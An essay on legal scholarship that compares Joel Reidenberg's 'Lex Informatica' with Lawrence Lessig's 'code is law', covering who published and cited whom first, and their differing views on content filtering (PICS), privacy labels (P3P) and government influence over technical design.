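# Joel Reidenberg's "Lex Informatica" and Lawrence Lessig's "Code Is Law": How the Two Ideas Relate

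## What Reidenberg and Lessig each argued

"Lex Informatica" and "code is law" are late-1990s names for closely related ideas about law and computers. Both start from the observation that people who design networks and software set rules for everyone who uses them. A password keeps strangers out of a website even without a trespass statute. Software that blocks copying limits what a buyer can do with a song, and that limit may be tighter or looser than the one in copyright law.

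Joel Reidenberg, a law professor at Fordham University in New York, worked on privacy and information law. In *Lex Informatica*, Reidenberg (1997) argued that technology and communication networks impose their own set of rules on flows of information, which he called "lex informatica." Lawrence Lessig, an American constitutional lawyer who taught at Chicago and later at Harvard, made the phrase "code is law" famous in his 1999 book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace*. Lessig (1999) gave a shorter version of the argument in *The Law of the Horse*, and Lessig (2006) revised the book's examples but kept its argument in *Code version 2.0*.

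### The dispute over regulating cyberspace

In the mid-1990s, many people who wrote about cyberspace believed that governments could not control it. John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, issued a "declaration of independence" telling governments that they had no sovereignty there. The lawyers David Johnson and David Post made the legal case in *Law And Borders* (1996). They argued that territorial law works because a government has power over people on its soil, what those people do mostly affects others nearby, the government's authority comes from the population it rules, and travellers who cross a border know that different rules now apply. In their view, the network breaks all four of these links between law and location, since a message travels as easily to another continent as to the next street and neither the sender nor the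 recipient needs to know where the other is.

Minnesota's attorney general, for instance, had claimed authority over gambling on a foreign web page because a Minnesota resident could open it. Johnson and Post replied that, by this reasoning, Singapore or Iraq could regulate American companies too, and every page would fall under every country's law. They proposed treating cyberspace as a separate place, with screens and passwords as its border, and letting the people who ran and used each part of it write the rules there. Governments would defer to those rules, much as they respect a foreign court's judgment or let a church or a stock exchange run its own affairs, as long as the rules did not damage the vital interests of people who never visit cyberspace.

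Johnson and Post also noticed that the borders between discussion groups in cyberspace consist entirely of software, and that anyone can put one up with a few lines of code. They took this as a reason to expect many different self-governing communities. The same observation provides most of the premise for Reidenberg's and Lessig's arguments.

Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, doubted that the law of cyberspace was a distinct subject. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, Easterbrook (1996) pointed out that courts decide many cases about horses, involving sales, kicks, veterinary care and prizes at shows, but a course on those cases would be a poor way to learn contract or tort. He thought students do better with the general rules, and that the same was true for computer networks. He argued that lawyers' beliefs about computers were probably false and would soon be out of date,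 and that copyright law had not yet adapted to the photocopier. His advice was mostly to leave people alone and to make property rights clear enough for them to bargain.

Easterbrook also proposed a technical standard, though it fits poorly with his other suggestions. Each file would carry its own copying terms, and programs would read the terms, negotiate and pay automatically. Software would then contain working rules for copying written by a standards body, which is very close to what Reidenberg later described.

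The dispute mixed up two questions, whether governments *can* regulate the online world and whether they *should*. Goldsmith (1998), in *Against Cyberanarchy*, gave the "regulation skeptics" their name and separated their factual claims from their normative ones. Lessig attacked the factual claim that governments could not regulate the online world, though Post (2000) was still arguing with him in *What Larry Doesn't Get* after Lessig's book came out. In the published introduction to *The Law of the Horse*, Lessig accepted Easterbrook's test that courses should "illuminate the entire law", but argued that the study of cyberspace passes it because it draws attention to how many tools other than legal commands a society has for constraining behaviour.

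### Reidenberg's account

Reidenberg based the name "Lex Informatica" on *lex mercatoria*, or law merchant, a body of commercial rules that grew out of the customs of merchants in medieval Europe. These merchants travelled between fairs and ports where local, feudal, royal and church laws differed, and the law merchant gave them common rules that did not depend on any one ruler. Reidenberg thought that people who use networks are in a similar position, because they pass through many countries' laws without noticing and also need ground rules that hold everywhere.

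Historically the state supplied such ground rules for information. Constitutions protect speech, and statutes say who owns a text or an invention. Many of these are default rules, meaning rules that apply unless someone changes them. Reidenberg argued that system designers now supply defaults as well, through technical standards, through the features they build in and through the settings they choose, and that users add local defaults of their own when they pick their preferences. He compared the two kinds of rule-making point by point:

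| | Legal regulation | Lex Informatica |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Law | Architecture and technical standards |
| Jurisdiction | Physical territory | The network |
| Content | The wording of statutes and court decisions | Technical capabilities and customary practices |
| Source | The state | Technologists |
| Customization | Contract | Configuration |
| Enforcement | Courts | Automatic execution |

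The framework that holds the rules together is law in a legal system and, in a network, the standards machines use to exchange data. The second row addresses Johnson and Post's worry about borders. A statute stops applying at the border, or at least becomes hard to enforce beyond it, while a rule in a mail protocol works the same way in Paris as in Texas.

Legal and technical rules seem to differ most in their content. A legal rule consists of words, whose meaning people can dispute, while a technical rule consists of what the system can and cannot do, together with the habits its users have formed. Legislatures and judges make legal rules, and engineers, companies and standards bodies make technical ones.

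Customization lets people replace a default that does not suit them. Two firms can override a default in commercial law by writing a contract, though they have to agree on it and perhaps pay lawyers. A user can override a technical default by changing a setting, which is often cheaper and may not need anyone else's consent. This works only if the designer provided the setting.

Finally, law and software differ in how their rules are enforced. A court acts after a breach, if somebody sues or prosecutes, while software applies its rule each time it runs.

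Reidenberg divides technical rules into immutable rules, which users cannot alter, and flexible rules, which they can reset. The "FROM" field of an e-mail involves both kinds. The message format provides a place for the sender's address, and ordinary users cannot change that. What appears in the field depends on how someone has configured the mail program, so a person who wants to write under another name can often do so by changing the configuration. People who never open the settings identify themselves in every message, and they may never have thought of this as a choice.

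His example of browser logs adds a complication, because whether a rule is flexible or immutable can depend solely on where the designer puts the file. A browser can record the pages its user visits. If the record is on the user's own computer, the user can delete it or switch the logging off. If it is on a machine that someone else controls, the user can do neither, even if the two logs contain identical information.

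Technical rules can also differ from the law, and when the technical rule is stricter, it is the one that binds in practice. American copyright law allows the owner of a computer program to make a backup copy, but copy protection that stops all copying prevents this. The owner still has the legal right but can no longer use it, and the copy protection takes effect without a judge hearing the owner's objection.

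The depth at which a designer places a rule therefore matters a great deal, because deeper rules are harder to evade and harder to correct. Suppose the rule is that every message must carry a verified identity. If one company builds it into one mail program, people who object can switch to another. If the rule is part of the protocol that all mail servers use, switching programs doesn't help, because a message without the identity will not arrive. A company can correct a mistake in its own program with an update. Correcting a protocol requires a standards body to agree on the change, software makers to rewrite their products, and thousands of operators to install them, all while old and new machines continue to exchange messages.

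### Lessig's four constraints

Lessig starts with the person whom rules constrain, drawn as a dot with four forces pressing on it: law, social norms, markets and architecture. His standard example is smoking, where a person's behavior depends on all four together. United States law forbids shops to sell cigarettes to children. Norms lead a smoker to ask before lighting up in someone else's car, though not at a picnic. The market sets the price of cigarettes. Their architecture matters too, because nicotine makes them hard to give up and a strong smell limits where people can smoke them.

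Lessig argues that the same four constraints operate online. Copyright and defamation law still apply there. Norms do too, so someone who talks about party politics in a knitting newsgroup will get abuse from the other members. Prices keep people out of some services, and when America Online, then a large internet provider, moved from hourly charges to a flat rate, busy signals kept people out instead. Code takes the place of architecture. Some sites require a password, while others admit anyone. Some keep traces that lead back to the visitor, and some allow encryption.

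Lessig uses "code" to mean the instructions embedded in the software and hardware that make cyberspace what it is. This includes everything from the Internet Protocol, which moves packets of data between machines, to the browsers and mail programs that run on top of it. Lessig expects the most sophisticated regulation in the upper layers. The internet follows an end-to-end design, which keeps the network simple and puts complicated functions, such as encryption, at the edges. On this view, many of the rules that matter are in applications, which are easier to change than a protocol.

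Lessig's answer to the regulation skeptics follows from the definition. They had said that the nature of cyberspace puts it beyond government's reach, and he replied that it "has no nature". Some features of the internet of 1999 did make regulation difficult, but his point was that many other designs could provide the same services, and that some of them would make users much easier to identify and control. He called the opposite view "is-ism", the assumption that cyberspace has to be the way it is. His example was copyright. Writers had declared it dead because anyone could make perfect copies at no cost, but people could do that only because the code of the day allowed it. Mark Stefik, at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, was already describing "trusted systems" that would let publishers sell the right to read a text once, or to read it without copying.

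If people can change code, governments can push them to change it. Law can act on a person directly, with a command and a threat. It can also act on the other three constraints, which Lessig calls indirect regulation. A government that wants less smoking can ban it directly. It can also tax cigarettes, which works through the market; pay for advertisements that make smoking look bad, which works through norms; or require manufacturers to cut the nicotine, which changes the product's architecture.

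The choice between these forms of regulation is partly about cost and partly about values. A legislature might deter car radio theft by threatening thieves with life imprisonment. It might work equally well for manufacturers to lock each radio electronically to its own car, so that a stolen one would not play. This could easily be cheaper, and it avoids a barbaric punishment for a small crime. But Lessig warns that the efficient method will not always be the just one.

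### Children and pornography, in a shop and online

Lessig's most fully developed example is how to keep children from buying pornography. In a shop, a statute may forbid the sale, other adults would shun a shopkeeper who made it, and pornography costs money, which children tend not to have. The law and the norm both depend on the shopkeeper being able to see that the customer is a child. Lessig calls age "self-authenticating" in physical space. A child could try a disguise, but it would be expensive and not very convincing.

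The arrangement also fails offline when no one sees the customer, because an unattended machine cannot distinguish a child from an adult. Lessig's *What Things Regulate Speech* opens with a 1995 California law that made it a crime to sell material harmful to minors from a vending machine unless the machine had a system for identifying adults.

A web server, like the vending machine, cannot distinguish an adult's request from a child's, and adults have no easy way to prove their age. Congress could therefore apply the shop's rule to the web word for word and get a much worse result, because the rule depended on the seller being able to tell a customer's age. It tried twice to write a rule for the web. The Supreme Court struck down part of the first law in *Reno v. ACLU* in 1997, and by early 1999 a federal court had blocked the second, which Lessig thought wrongly put the burden on adults.

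His alternative was a law requiring browser manufacturers to include a "kids-mode", which a parent could switch on and protect with a password. A browser in that mode would signal to each site that its user was a minor, but would send nothing else that identified the child. Sites that received the signal would have to block pages harmful to minors and could not collect personal data from that visitor beyond what the request required. Adults would not have to prove their age. Two companies made about nine in ten browsers at the time, so the government could easily have identified whom to regulate. To check on the sites, the FBI could run a program that browsed in kids-mode and reported any adult material it reached.

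This law changes one feature of the architecture and requires nothing of children themselves. It lets a site know roughly whether a visitor is a child, as a shopkeeper can by looking, so the old rule against selling to children can work again. Lessig offered the scheme to show that such a law was possible, without insisting that anyone should pass it. It does not fully answer Johnson and Post, because a site in another country might ignore the signal, and an American prosecutor could do little about it. But they claimed that efforts to impose local law on the network would probably be futile, and a measure that reached most browsers and every American site would have a substantial effect.

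### What the two accounts share

Both writers hold that a design choice can be a rule even if nobody intended one. Lessig's second main example, privacy, closely resembles Reidenberg's browser log. If a guard wrote down a shopper's name at the door and an employee followed with a stopwatch, the shopper would notice and could leave. An online shop can record the same things without the customer seeing it happen. This hidden monitoring resulted from how browsers and servers happened to work, together with a law that gave customers no property in the data, and not from a legislature's decision to allow it.

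Reidenberg and Lessig also agree that these rules are made by people whose job is to build products and standards. Reidenberg calls them "technologists" and Lessig calls them "code writers". These people may be thinking about speed, convenience or what will sell when they decide how much a stranger can learn about a user.

Law and technical rules also differ in timing. Police and courts respond after somebody has acted, whereas a lock works beforehand, even on a thief who did not know it was there. Lessig calls such constraints self-executing, and Reidenberg makes the same point in the last row of his table. Lessig gives the example of nuclear missiles. The original design relied on crews in the silos to obey a launch order, and tests showed that they did not always do so. Wiring every missile to one button would be more reliable, but it would also remove the last person who might refuse.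 Both writers claim only that a technical rule takes effect without anyone having to decide to enforce it in the particular case. Such rules can still be broken, since people pick locks and programmers write tools to defeat copy protection.

Finally, both hold that law can change the technology. Reidenberg addressed his article to policymakers, who he said must "understand, consciously recognize, and encourage" Lex Informatica. Lessig gives the example of digital audio tape, which let people make perfect copies of recordings, and of the copies as well. Through the Audio Home Recording Act, Congress required manufacturers to put a chip in each recorder that allowed a limited number of personal copies but degraded any copy of a copy. The law thus made the new machines lose quality in the way older tape always had because of how it worked.

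## Who published first, and who cited whom

Reidenberg published "Lex Informatica" more than a year before Lessig's book came out, but "Lex Informatica" repeatedly cites an article Lessig wrote in 1996 about the constitution and cyberspace. This makes it harder to say that Lessig simply popularized Reidenberg's idea. Both men also had predecessors, several of whom were not lawyers.

### The order of publication

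Reidenberg started before Lessig. The subtitle of his 1993 article, "Rules of the Road for Global Electronic Highways: Merging the Trade and Technical Paradigms", suggests that he was already thinking about technical standards alongside trade law as a source of rules for networks.

Lessig came to the subject from constitutional law. In the early 1990s he belonged to a centre at the University of Chicago that studied the new democracies of Eastern Europe. He writes in *Code version 2.0* that when he taught the law of cyberspace at Yale in the spring of 1995, his students' certainty that no government could control the internet reminded him of what people in those countries had believed about the state just after communism fell. In 1996, volume 45 of the *Emory Law Journal* published both Lessig's "Reading the Constitution in Cyberspace" (starting on page 869) and Reidenberg's "Governing Networks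 and Rule-Making in Cyberspace" (starting on page 911), so neither man can claim to have published first that year.

The *Texas Law Review* published "Lex Informatica" in February 1998, in a volume that had begun in 1997, so citations give either year. Lessig's theory also appeared in print in 1998, in his *Journal of Legal Studies* article "The New Chicago School." He later said that he had drawn his analysis of the four constraints from this article. His book applying the theory to the internet at length came after the article.

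The slogan followed on April 9, 1999, in *The Code Is the Law*, a column for the magazine *The Industry Standard*. Lessig (1999) wrote that activists should watch the code written in Silicon Valley ("West Coast Code") as closely as the code written in Congress ("East Coast Code"). His draft of "The Law of the Horse" is dated April 14. That year, the *Harvard Law Review* published the final article and Basic Books published *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace*. *Code version 2.0* followed in 2006, after volunteers had commented on the old text and edited it on a wiki.

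### Reidenberg's citations of Lessig

In "Lex Informatica", Reidenberg thanks Lessig for comments on drafts. He also cites Lessig's Emory article in seven footnotes (5, 86, 93, 107, 159, 168 and 171), and in note 86 he says Lessig had argued "a similar point".

These citations show that Reidenberg thought others were working on the subject too. They also show that Lessig knew something of the argument before February 1998, so if he later failed to cite "Lex Informatica" where one might expect it, it was not because he was unaware of it.

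### Lessig's citations of Reidenberg

Lessig's citations are less consistent. In a footnote to the April 1999 draft, he says that several scholars have started to write about what he calls "the law in code", and he lists four articles in this order: Reidenberg's "Governing Networks", Johnson and Post's "Law and Borders", Ethan Katsh's "Software Worlds and the First Amendment", and Andrew Shapiro's "The Disappearance of Cyberspace and the Rise of Code".

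The footnote shows that Lessig thought several people were working on the idea, and that he counted Reidenberg among them because of the 1996 article. We can't infer much from the order of the list, since the first three articles all date from 1996 and the list is not alphabetical.

It is odd, though, that Lessig cited that article but not "Lex Informatica", which had been in print for fourteen months and which he had commented on in draft. He does not cite it when he introduces the four constraints, where he refers to his own "New Chicago School", or when he explains how copy-protection software could take away uses that copyright law permits, which is very close to Reidenberg's example of the backup copy. He knew of Reidenberg's other work, because the section on privacy cites a 1998 study of European data protection by Reidenberg and Paul Schwartz.

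Lessig does not mention Reidenberg in his April 1999 column either, but the omission matters less there because magazine columns have no footnotes. He names one source, Mitch Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus and co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, and whose slogan was "Architecture is politics." Lessig does not present "the code is law" as his own invention. He describes "the coming of age of this simple idea" and says that civil-rights groups were beginning to understand it.

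### The sentence Lessig changed

Lessig rewrote a relevant passage of his book between editions. *Regulation by Software* (Grimmelmann, 2005) uses the 1999 version as an epigraph, which ends, "As William Mitchell puts it, this code is cyberspace's 'law.' Code is law." The sentence crediting Mitchell does not name Reidenberg.

In 2006 Lessig kept the reference to Mitchell and added a new one: "'Lex Informatica,' as Joel Reidenberg first put it, or better, 'code is law.'" Lessig credits Reidenberg much more plainly here than in the 1999 draft, and does so in the main text of the first chapter.

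By "first", Lessig could mean that Reidenberg was the first to state the idea, or only that he was the first to use the Latin name. The endnotes support the narrower reading. About Mitchell, Lessig writes, "In much of this book, I work out Mitchell's idea", and he adds that he drew the metaphor from others as well, citing Katsh. About Reidenberg, he says only that "Lex Informatica" discusses a "related notion". By Lessig's own account, then, he drew mainly on Mitchell.

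Reidenberg's absence from Lessig's acknowledgments is poor evidence that Lessig owed him nothing. In the preface to the first edition, as reprinted in 2006, Lessig thanks dozens of people, including the law professors Yochai Benkler, James Boyle, Mark Lemley, David Post and Pamela Samuelson, and credits "many arguments with David Johnson". He also leaves out Mitchell, although he says he spent much of the book working out Mitchell's idea.

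The reprinted preface also differs slightly from the original. In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), Lessig wrote that "three years later" the science-fiction writers' predictions were no longer fiction, citing the fight over MP3 files. The reprint has "ten years later" and a discussion of peer-to-peer file sharing. He may have revised the thanks as well.

### Earlier claimants

William Mitchell, an architect and the dean of MIT's school of architecture, has a better claim than Reidenberg or Lessig to having first called code the law of cyberspace. Lessig credits him in both editions and cites page 111 of his book *City of Bits*. MIT Press published it in 1995, a year before the two Emory articles and three years before "Lex Informatica".

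Several legal scholars had written about rules in software by the time "Lex Informatica" appeared. Katsh, who studied law and computers at the University of Massachusetts, published "Software Worlds" in 1996, in the same volume of the *University of Chicago Legal Forum* as Easterbrook's attack on the law of cyberspace. Johnson and Post noted the same year that software formed the borders between online groups. In 1997 James Boyle published "Foucault in Cyberspace: Surveillance, Sovereignty, and Hardwired Censors". Grimmelmann describes it as a notable early reply to Johnson and Post.

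Programmers had been arguing about such rules for much longer. In an endnote, Lessig cites Steven Levy's 1984 book *Hackers* for the example of Richard Stallman, who organized resistance at MIT when passwords began to appear on its computers. A password is an architecture that lets whoever runs a machine decide who may use it, and the people who objected understood this without a theory of regulation. Lessig also writes in the endnotes that the Electronic Frontier Foundation had changed Kapor's slogan to "architecture is policy", and that he prefers the original.

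Lessig took his forecast of what the internet would become from two science-fiction writers, Vernor Vinge and Tom Maddox, who matter only for that part of his argument. He says in the preface that his book continues the stories they told at a conference in the spring of 1996. Vinge described a future in which networked chips would give governments perfect means of enforcement, and Maddox added that business would help build the system because commerce does better in a well-regulated world. Lessig's claim that code regulates could be true even if this forecast turned out to be wrong.

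Lessig's general model of regulation also had precedents. Grimmelmann thinks the first systematic analysis of different kinds of constraint on behavior was probably *Order Without Law*, Robert Ellickson's 1991 book about how neighbours settle disputes. Lessig says in the appendix to *Code* that *Local Code*, by the architect Michael Sorkin, suggests every feature of the model, including the blurred line between law and architecture in building codes.

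The name "Lex Informatica" was in print before Reidenberg's article. *The Law and Economics of Internet Norms* cites a 1997 student note by Aron Mefford, "Lex Informatica: Foundations of Law on the Internet". The citation appears in a list of works whose approach resembles David Post's, so Mefford may have used the name for something nearer to the self-government that Johnson and Post wanted. Mefford did not necessarily coin the name. Reidenberg had shown drafts to other people before February 1998, and the two could also have reached it independently, since the phrase is an easy variation on *lex mercatoria*.

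### Later verdicts

Grimmelmann, then a law student at Yale, made the best-known judgment on priority in a footnote, where he called "Lex Informatica" the "most important intellectual precursor of Lessig's popular formulation". In the main text, where he doesn't mention Reidenberg, he credits Lessig with two insights, that code regulates and that it does so in the way physical architecture does, and says that Lessig "opened up an entire line of study".

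The two statements are compatible if we read "popular formulation" literally. Grimmelmann is comparing "Lex Informatica" with the 1999 works that made the phrase famous, and it came before them. But "precursor" suggests that Reidenberg influenced Lessig, and the footnotes of "Lex Informatica" show that Reidenberg had been reading Lessig too.

Grimmelmann's later description fits the dates better. In *Introduction to The Law of Software*, written for a course on software and law, he calls "Lex Informatica" "the other canonical article" that made a similar argument at a similar time. He still says that "The Law of the Horse" did more than any other single work of scholarship to create and define internet law, and he lists Reidenberg's article among the additional resources.

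A 2025 article in the *Journal of Ethics and Legal Technologies* goes further and credits Reidenberg with introducing the idea. That is too strong if the idea is simply that software can regulate people as law does. Mitchell had published that idea in *City of Bits* by 1995, and programmers had argued over particular cases of it before then. The best evidence for Reidenberg is "Rules of the Road", which appeared in 1993. But it treats technical standards as one source of rules for networks, which is a more modest claim than calling code the law of cyberspace, so it is better evidence that Reidenberg was early than that he was first.

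Reidenberg has a stronger claim to the developed theory of technical rules. Others had remarked that software sets rules, but Reidenberg compared those rules with law point by point, and he published the comparison more than a year before "The Law of the Horse" and *Code*. His claim does not extend to the theory of four constraints, which concerns regulation in general and which Lessig built from other materials. Nothing in the record suggests that Lessig took it from Reidenberg.

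Lessig made the slogan "code is law" famous, but he does not claim to have invented it. In the 2006 edition, he remarks that lawyers get bothered "when I echo this slogan".

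## Where they differ: government, filtering and accountability

Lessig's theory covers more ground than Reidenberg's. Reidenberg deals only with technical rules about information, which he treats as a system parallel to law. In note 7 of "Lex Informatica", he sets aside the norms of online communities, although those also affect what people write to each other. Lessig meant his four constraints to cover regulation of any kind. In "The Law of the Horse", he counts as regulation a frown at a racist joke, a railway line that separates two neighbourhoods, and the weight of an object too heavy for a thief to lift.

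Reidenberg dealt with only one kind of rule, so he could explain in detail how officials might influence it. Lessig says less about methods and more about when a government should not use them.

### Six ways to influence design

Reidenberg lists six tools for governments. A government can use the bully pulpit, with officials praising, scolding or threatening companies to get them to change their products. It can participate in standards bodies by sending its own experts. It can fund research, as the US Defense Department did with the network that became the internet. It can use procurement, since a company that wants to sell to the federal government will build what the government asks for and may then sell the same product to others. It can regulate behavior by making companies liable for a result and leaving them to find a technical way to avoid it. Finally, it can regulate the standard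 itself by telling manufacturers what their equipment has to do.

Reidenberg's example of wiretap-ready equipment comes from a 1994 American law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act. New telephone technology was making it harder for the police to listen in on calls, so Congress required telephone companies to ensure that their networks could still be lawfully wiretapped. Congress specified what the networks had to be able to do and let industry bodies write the technical specifications. A company that followed those specifications would satisfy the law.

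The Clipper Chip, another of his examples, failed. The Clinton administration proposed this chip in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls, with the government keeping access to the keys so that investigators with legal authority could decrypt them. Officials didn't force private buyers to use the chip. They hoped that federal purchases would make it a common standard, but procurement and persuasion weren't enough, because few other people wanted encryption that the government could undo.

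### Who answers for an indirect rule

Lessig's main worry about indirect regulation is that people may not realize the government is responsible for it. In *Code*, he gives the example of a rule that stopped doctors in federally funded family-planning clinics from discussing abortion with their patients. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in *Rust v. Sullivan* in 1991. A patient who heard nothing about abortion might well take the silence as her doctor's medical judgment. The government could therefore influence her decision without having to defend its policy to her.

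Software can hide responsibility. Someone who tries to open a page and gets an error message can't easily tell whether a law, a company's policy or a bug is to blame.

Reidenberg knew about this problem. In note 184 he credits Lessig with raising the normative question and leaves it to future work, so his guide to influencing technology doesn't settle when a government ought to do so. Lessig hadn't fully settled it either. In "The Law of the Horse" he says constitutional law has yet to give a good answer on how far law may co-opt the other constraints.

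Some of the six tools make it harder than others to see who is responsible. Congress voted publicly on the wiretap law, so people who dislike it know whom to blame. A president who uses the bully pulpit is harder to hold to account, because the company makes the final decision. In July 1997 President Clinton urged every internet site to label its own content, whether or not it had material harmful to children. Lessig called such pressure "bullying" and pointed out that First Amendment doctrine did not yet count it as state action. A court could strike down a statute that required labels, but it could probably do nothing if a president persuaded the industry to adopt the same labels.

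### One page, three filters

Sites that wanted to label themselves could already use a technical standard, the Platform for Internet Content Selection (PICS). According to The American Prospect (2001), the web's designers began planning PICS while Congress was still working on the Communications Decency Act, the law at issue in *Reno v. ACLU*. They wanted recipients to be able to block offensive material, so that the government would not need to ban sending it.

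The World Wide Web Consortium, which develops web standards, separated labeling pages from blocking them. Anyone could write labels in a common format or write software that used the labels to block pages. The Christian right and the atheist left could each rate the same pages, and each household could pick the ratings it trusted.

Reidenberg liked PICS because it lets the recipient decide, so two households or two countries can follow different policies without agreeing on a definition of indecency. Suppose a health clinic publishes a page that shows teenagers how to use a condom. One rating service labels it as sex education and another labels it as sexually explicit. A parent who trusts the second service can set the family's browser to block the page, while the neighbours choose the first service and let it through.

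An internet provider could apply the same filter to all its customers. Reidenberg favoured using law to encourage filtering, by imposing liability for forbidden content and giving those who filter a safe harbour from that liability. This is his tool of regulated behavior, since the government would not have to specify any software. But the provider then has a strong incentive to block too much, because it loses very little by blocking the clinic's page and might be sued for letting it through.

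A state could also order every provider in the country to filter by the state's preferred labels. Lessig reported in 1998 that Taiwan had begun exploring a scheme like this.

Lessig objected to PICS because parents, providers and the state could all use it equally well. He called it "doubly neutral", meaning that it works with any set of values and that anyone between the publisher and the reader can impose it. He did not object to neutrality about values, but he thought free speech required a design that favoured the reader's control over everyone else's.

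He also worried that people wouldn't know about the filtering. A search engine could drop the clinic's page from its results, and even a user who had switched off every filter at home would never learn that the page existed. In *Rating the Net* (1997), an early analysis of these systems, the law professor Jonathan Weinberg reported that the designers of PICS had considered making software disclose such filtering but decided against it.

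In *Tyranny in the Infrastructure*, published in *Wired*, Lessig (1997) had already argued that PICS might be worse than the Communications Decency Act. In an interview that year with ILPN, an internet-law publication, he said that activists who had supported PICS because it looked like private action were beginning to see it as "a bargain with the devil". In the free speech chapter of *Code*, he objects even to filters people choose for themselves, because citizens who can screen out every problem that is not their own still vote for the leaders who have to deal with those problems.

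Defenders of PICS replied that China could censor the web with or without it. Lessig answered that PICS would make censorship cheaper, because once one service has rated the web, translating its ratings into another scheme costs much less than rating it again from scratch. He worried less about China than about governments, employers and school boards that would never rate the web themselves but might buy someone else's labels.

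The lawyer Mike Godwin argued that critics should attack bad uses of a technology and leave the technology alone. Lessig asked him to imagine a cheap bullet that worked normally on adults but bounced off children. If manufacturers could make such a bullet, it would be reasonable to criticize both the people who shoot children and the manufacturers who sell the ordinary kind.

In 1998 Lessig proposed a narrower law, which he called "CDA 2.0". It would cover only material that adults have a right to see and children do not. Sites offering such material would have to check their visitors' ages, and the Commerce Department would provide cheap digital certificates that proved a person's age without giving a name. The clinic would not have to do anything, because Lessig thought sex education was plainly outside the law's legitimate reach. He admitted that penalties can frighten speakers into silence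 in a way that filters do not, and that foreign sites could mostly ignore an American law. He accepted these drawbacks because a system for checking ages does not easily turn into one for blocking political speech. By the following year he had moved on to the "kids-mode" browser, which does not require adults to have certificates.

Weinberg was more concerned with the quality of the ratings, with good reason given the blocking programs already on sale. One of them, CyberSitter, deleted controversial words, so it could turn the sentence "President Clinton opposes homosexual marriage" into "President Clinton opposes marriage". Another product blocked vegetarian pages because it associated them with the animal rights movement. Reidenberg takes up Weinberg's criticisms in note 186. His general account suggests a partial answer, since a recipient who finds one rating service crude can switch to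 another. That works for a parent, but not for a customer whose provider has already made the choice and who may not know there was one.

PICS never became as important as either man expected. Michael Froomkin, another law professor, had objected at the time that Lessig had not shown PICS would become a standard. Lessig conceded the point and said he meant to describe a danger, not predict it. Most sites never labelled themselves, and in 2009 the Consortium replaced PICS with a labelling format called POWDER.

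Lessig was right, though, that filters sold to parents would spread to institutions. By 1998 Loudoun County, Virginia, used blocking software in all its public libraries. Lessig expected the courts to prohibit such extensive filtering, and a federal court struck down Loudoun's policy that year. But Congress then made some federal library funding conditional on filters, and in 2003 the Supreme Court upheld that law, partly because adults could ask a librarian to switch the filter off.

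### Labels for privacy

The two men agreed much more about privacy. The Platform for Privacy Preferences, or P3P, applied the idea behind PICS to personal data. A site would publish its privacy policy in a form that software could read, and the browser would warn users if the policy conflicted with their preferences. Reidenberg had published an article in 1997 on adapting labels and filters for data protection. Lessig attacked PICS, but said in a footnote to that attack that its "most obvious virtue" was that people could use the same kind of labels to avoid sites that did not protect their privacy.

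In *Code version 2.0*, Lessig supported P3P as long as the law backed it up. He complained that the government had pushed sites to post written policies, which almost nobody reads, without also requiring machine-readable ones. In the first edition he had wanted to give people a property right in their personal data. After critics rejected this, he adopted William McGeveran's suggestion that a site's P3P statement be a binding offer, so that a user who accepted it would have an enforceable contract. If the law also required sites to publish these statements, this would be a good example of what Reidenberg meant by a regulated standard.

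Lessig also admits that P3P would allow "upstream control", the feature he had found so dangerous in PICS. He tolerates it in P3P because he thinks individuals should control information about themselves and public authorities should help them do it. His argument against PICS was mainly about speech, and much of it concerned what the First Amendment allows Congress to promote. That argument would not apply easily to Germany, where, as Lessig notes, speech promoting the Nazi Party is illegal.

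P3P never received the legal support that Lessig thought it needed. The Consortium stopped developing it in 2006, after too few browser makers showed interest.

### Is Lessig's theory too flat?

The law professor Julie Cohen (2021), in *From Lex Informatica to the Control Revolution*, prefers Reidenberg's account. She describes Lessig's book as offering a "simple, flat taxonomy of regulatory forces", each supposedly different in kind and origin, and credits Reidenberg with showing the complex interplay between them that Lessig missed. She attributes part of the difference to Reidenberg's training in both North American and European legal thought, which led him to ask how public authority could enter standard-setting. She argues that Lessig emphasized markets, norms and the bottom-up solutions they might produce, an emphasis that suited the neoliberal mood of the 1990s.

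This criticism is too harsh as a description of what Lessig wrote. In "The Law of the Horse", he says that the four constraints "operate together" and that each influences the others in ways too complex for any simple description. For example, a norm against selling blood can prevent a market in it, and cheap building materials make architecture easier to change. He says he will concentrate on the effects of law and architecture and leave the other interactions aside. His plan for P3P also depends on interplay, since a legal rule spreads a technology that lets people make enforceable bargains. He does not trust markets to produce this interplay, and the privacy chapter of *Code version 2.0* ends by declaring that "Laissez-faire will not cut it."

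Cohen has a better case about the level of detail. Lessig's diagram has an arrow from law to architecture, which he illustrates with particular statutes a legislature might pass. Reidenberg describes several ways an official could influence architecture, including some that involve no statute. His article would therefore be more useful to a civil servant who wanted to influence a standard quickly.

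Cohen also thinks that both texts discuss how law and technology regulate people but miss how technology changes legal institutions. Companies now settle many small consumer disputes through private systems that run on networked software, usually without a published opinion explaining the rule they applied. Neither Lessig's warning about hidden government nor Reidenberg's six tools was designed to address this accountability problem.

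### Software, buildings and collective choice

In "Regulation by Software", Grimmelmann argues that Lessig was wrong to treat software as a kind of architecture. Both constrain people immediately, but software also applies explicit rules, as law does. Grimmelmann identifies four features of software that matter in deciding whether to regulate with it. It follows rigid rules and cannot exercise judgment, its workings may be hidden, users cannot simply ignore it, and it can fail suddenly because of a bug or an attack. CyberSitter's edit of the sentence about President Clinton illustrates the first feature, since a human censor would have noticed that the result was false.

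Lessig recognized one of these differences in 1998, when he wrote that no space is more "plastic" than cyberspace, meaning that people can redesign it far more easily than they can rebuild a city. But he didn't work out what follows from the others.

The criticism weakens Reidenberg's argument less, because he compared technical rules with legal ones and did not rely on an analogy with buildings. His table already includes automatic execution, but it has no rows for transparency or sudden failure, two of the ways in which programs and statutes differ most. People can read a statute before they act, and a typing error in one clause rarely stops the legal system from working.

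In "What Larry Doesn't Get", Post agrees with Lessig that code embeds values. Lessig infers that citizens should choose those values together, through politics. Post thinks this doesn't follow, and that values are safer when many people choose for themselves among many different designs, without coordination or coercion.

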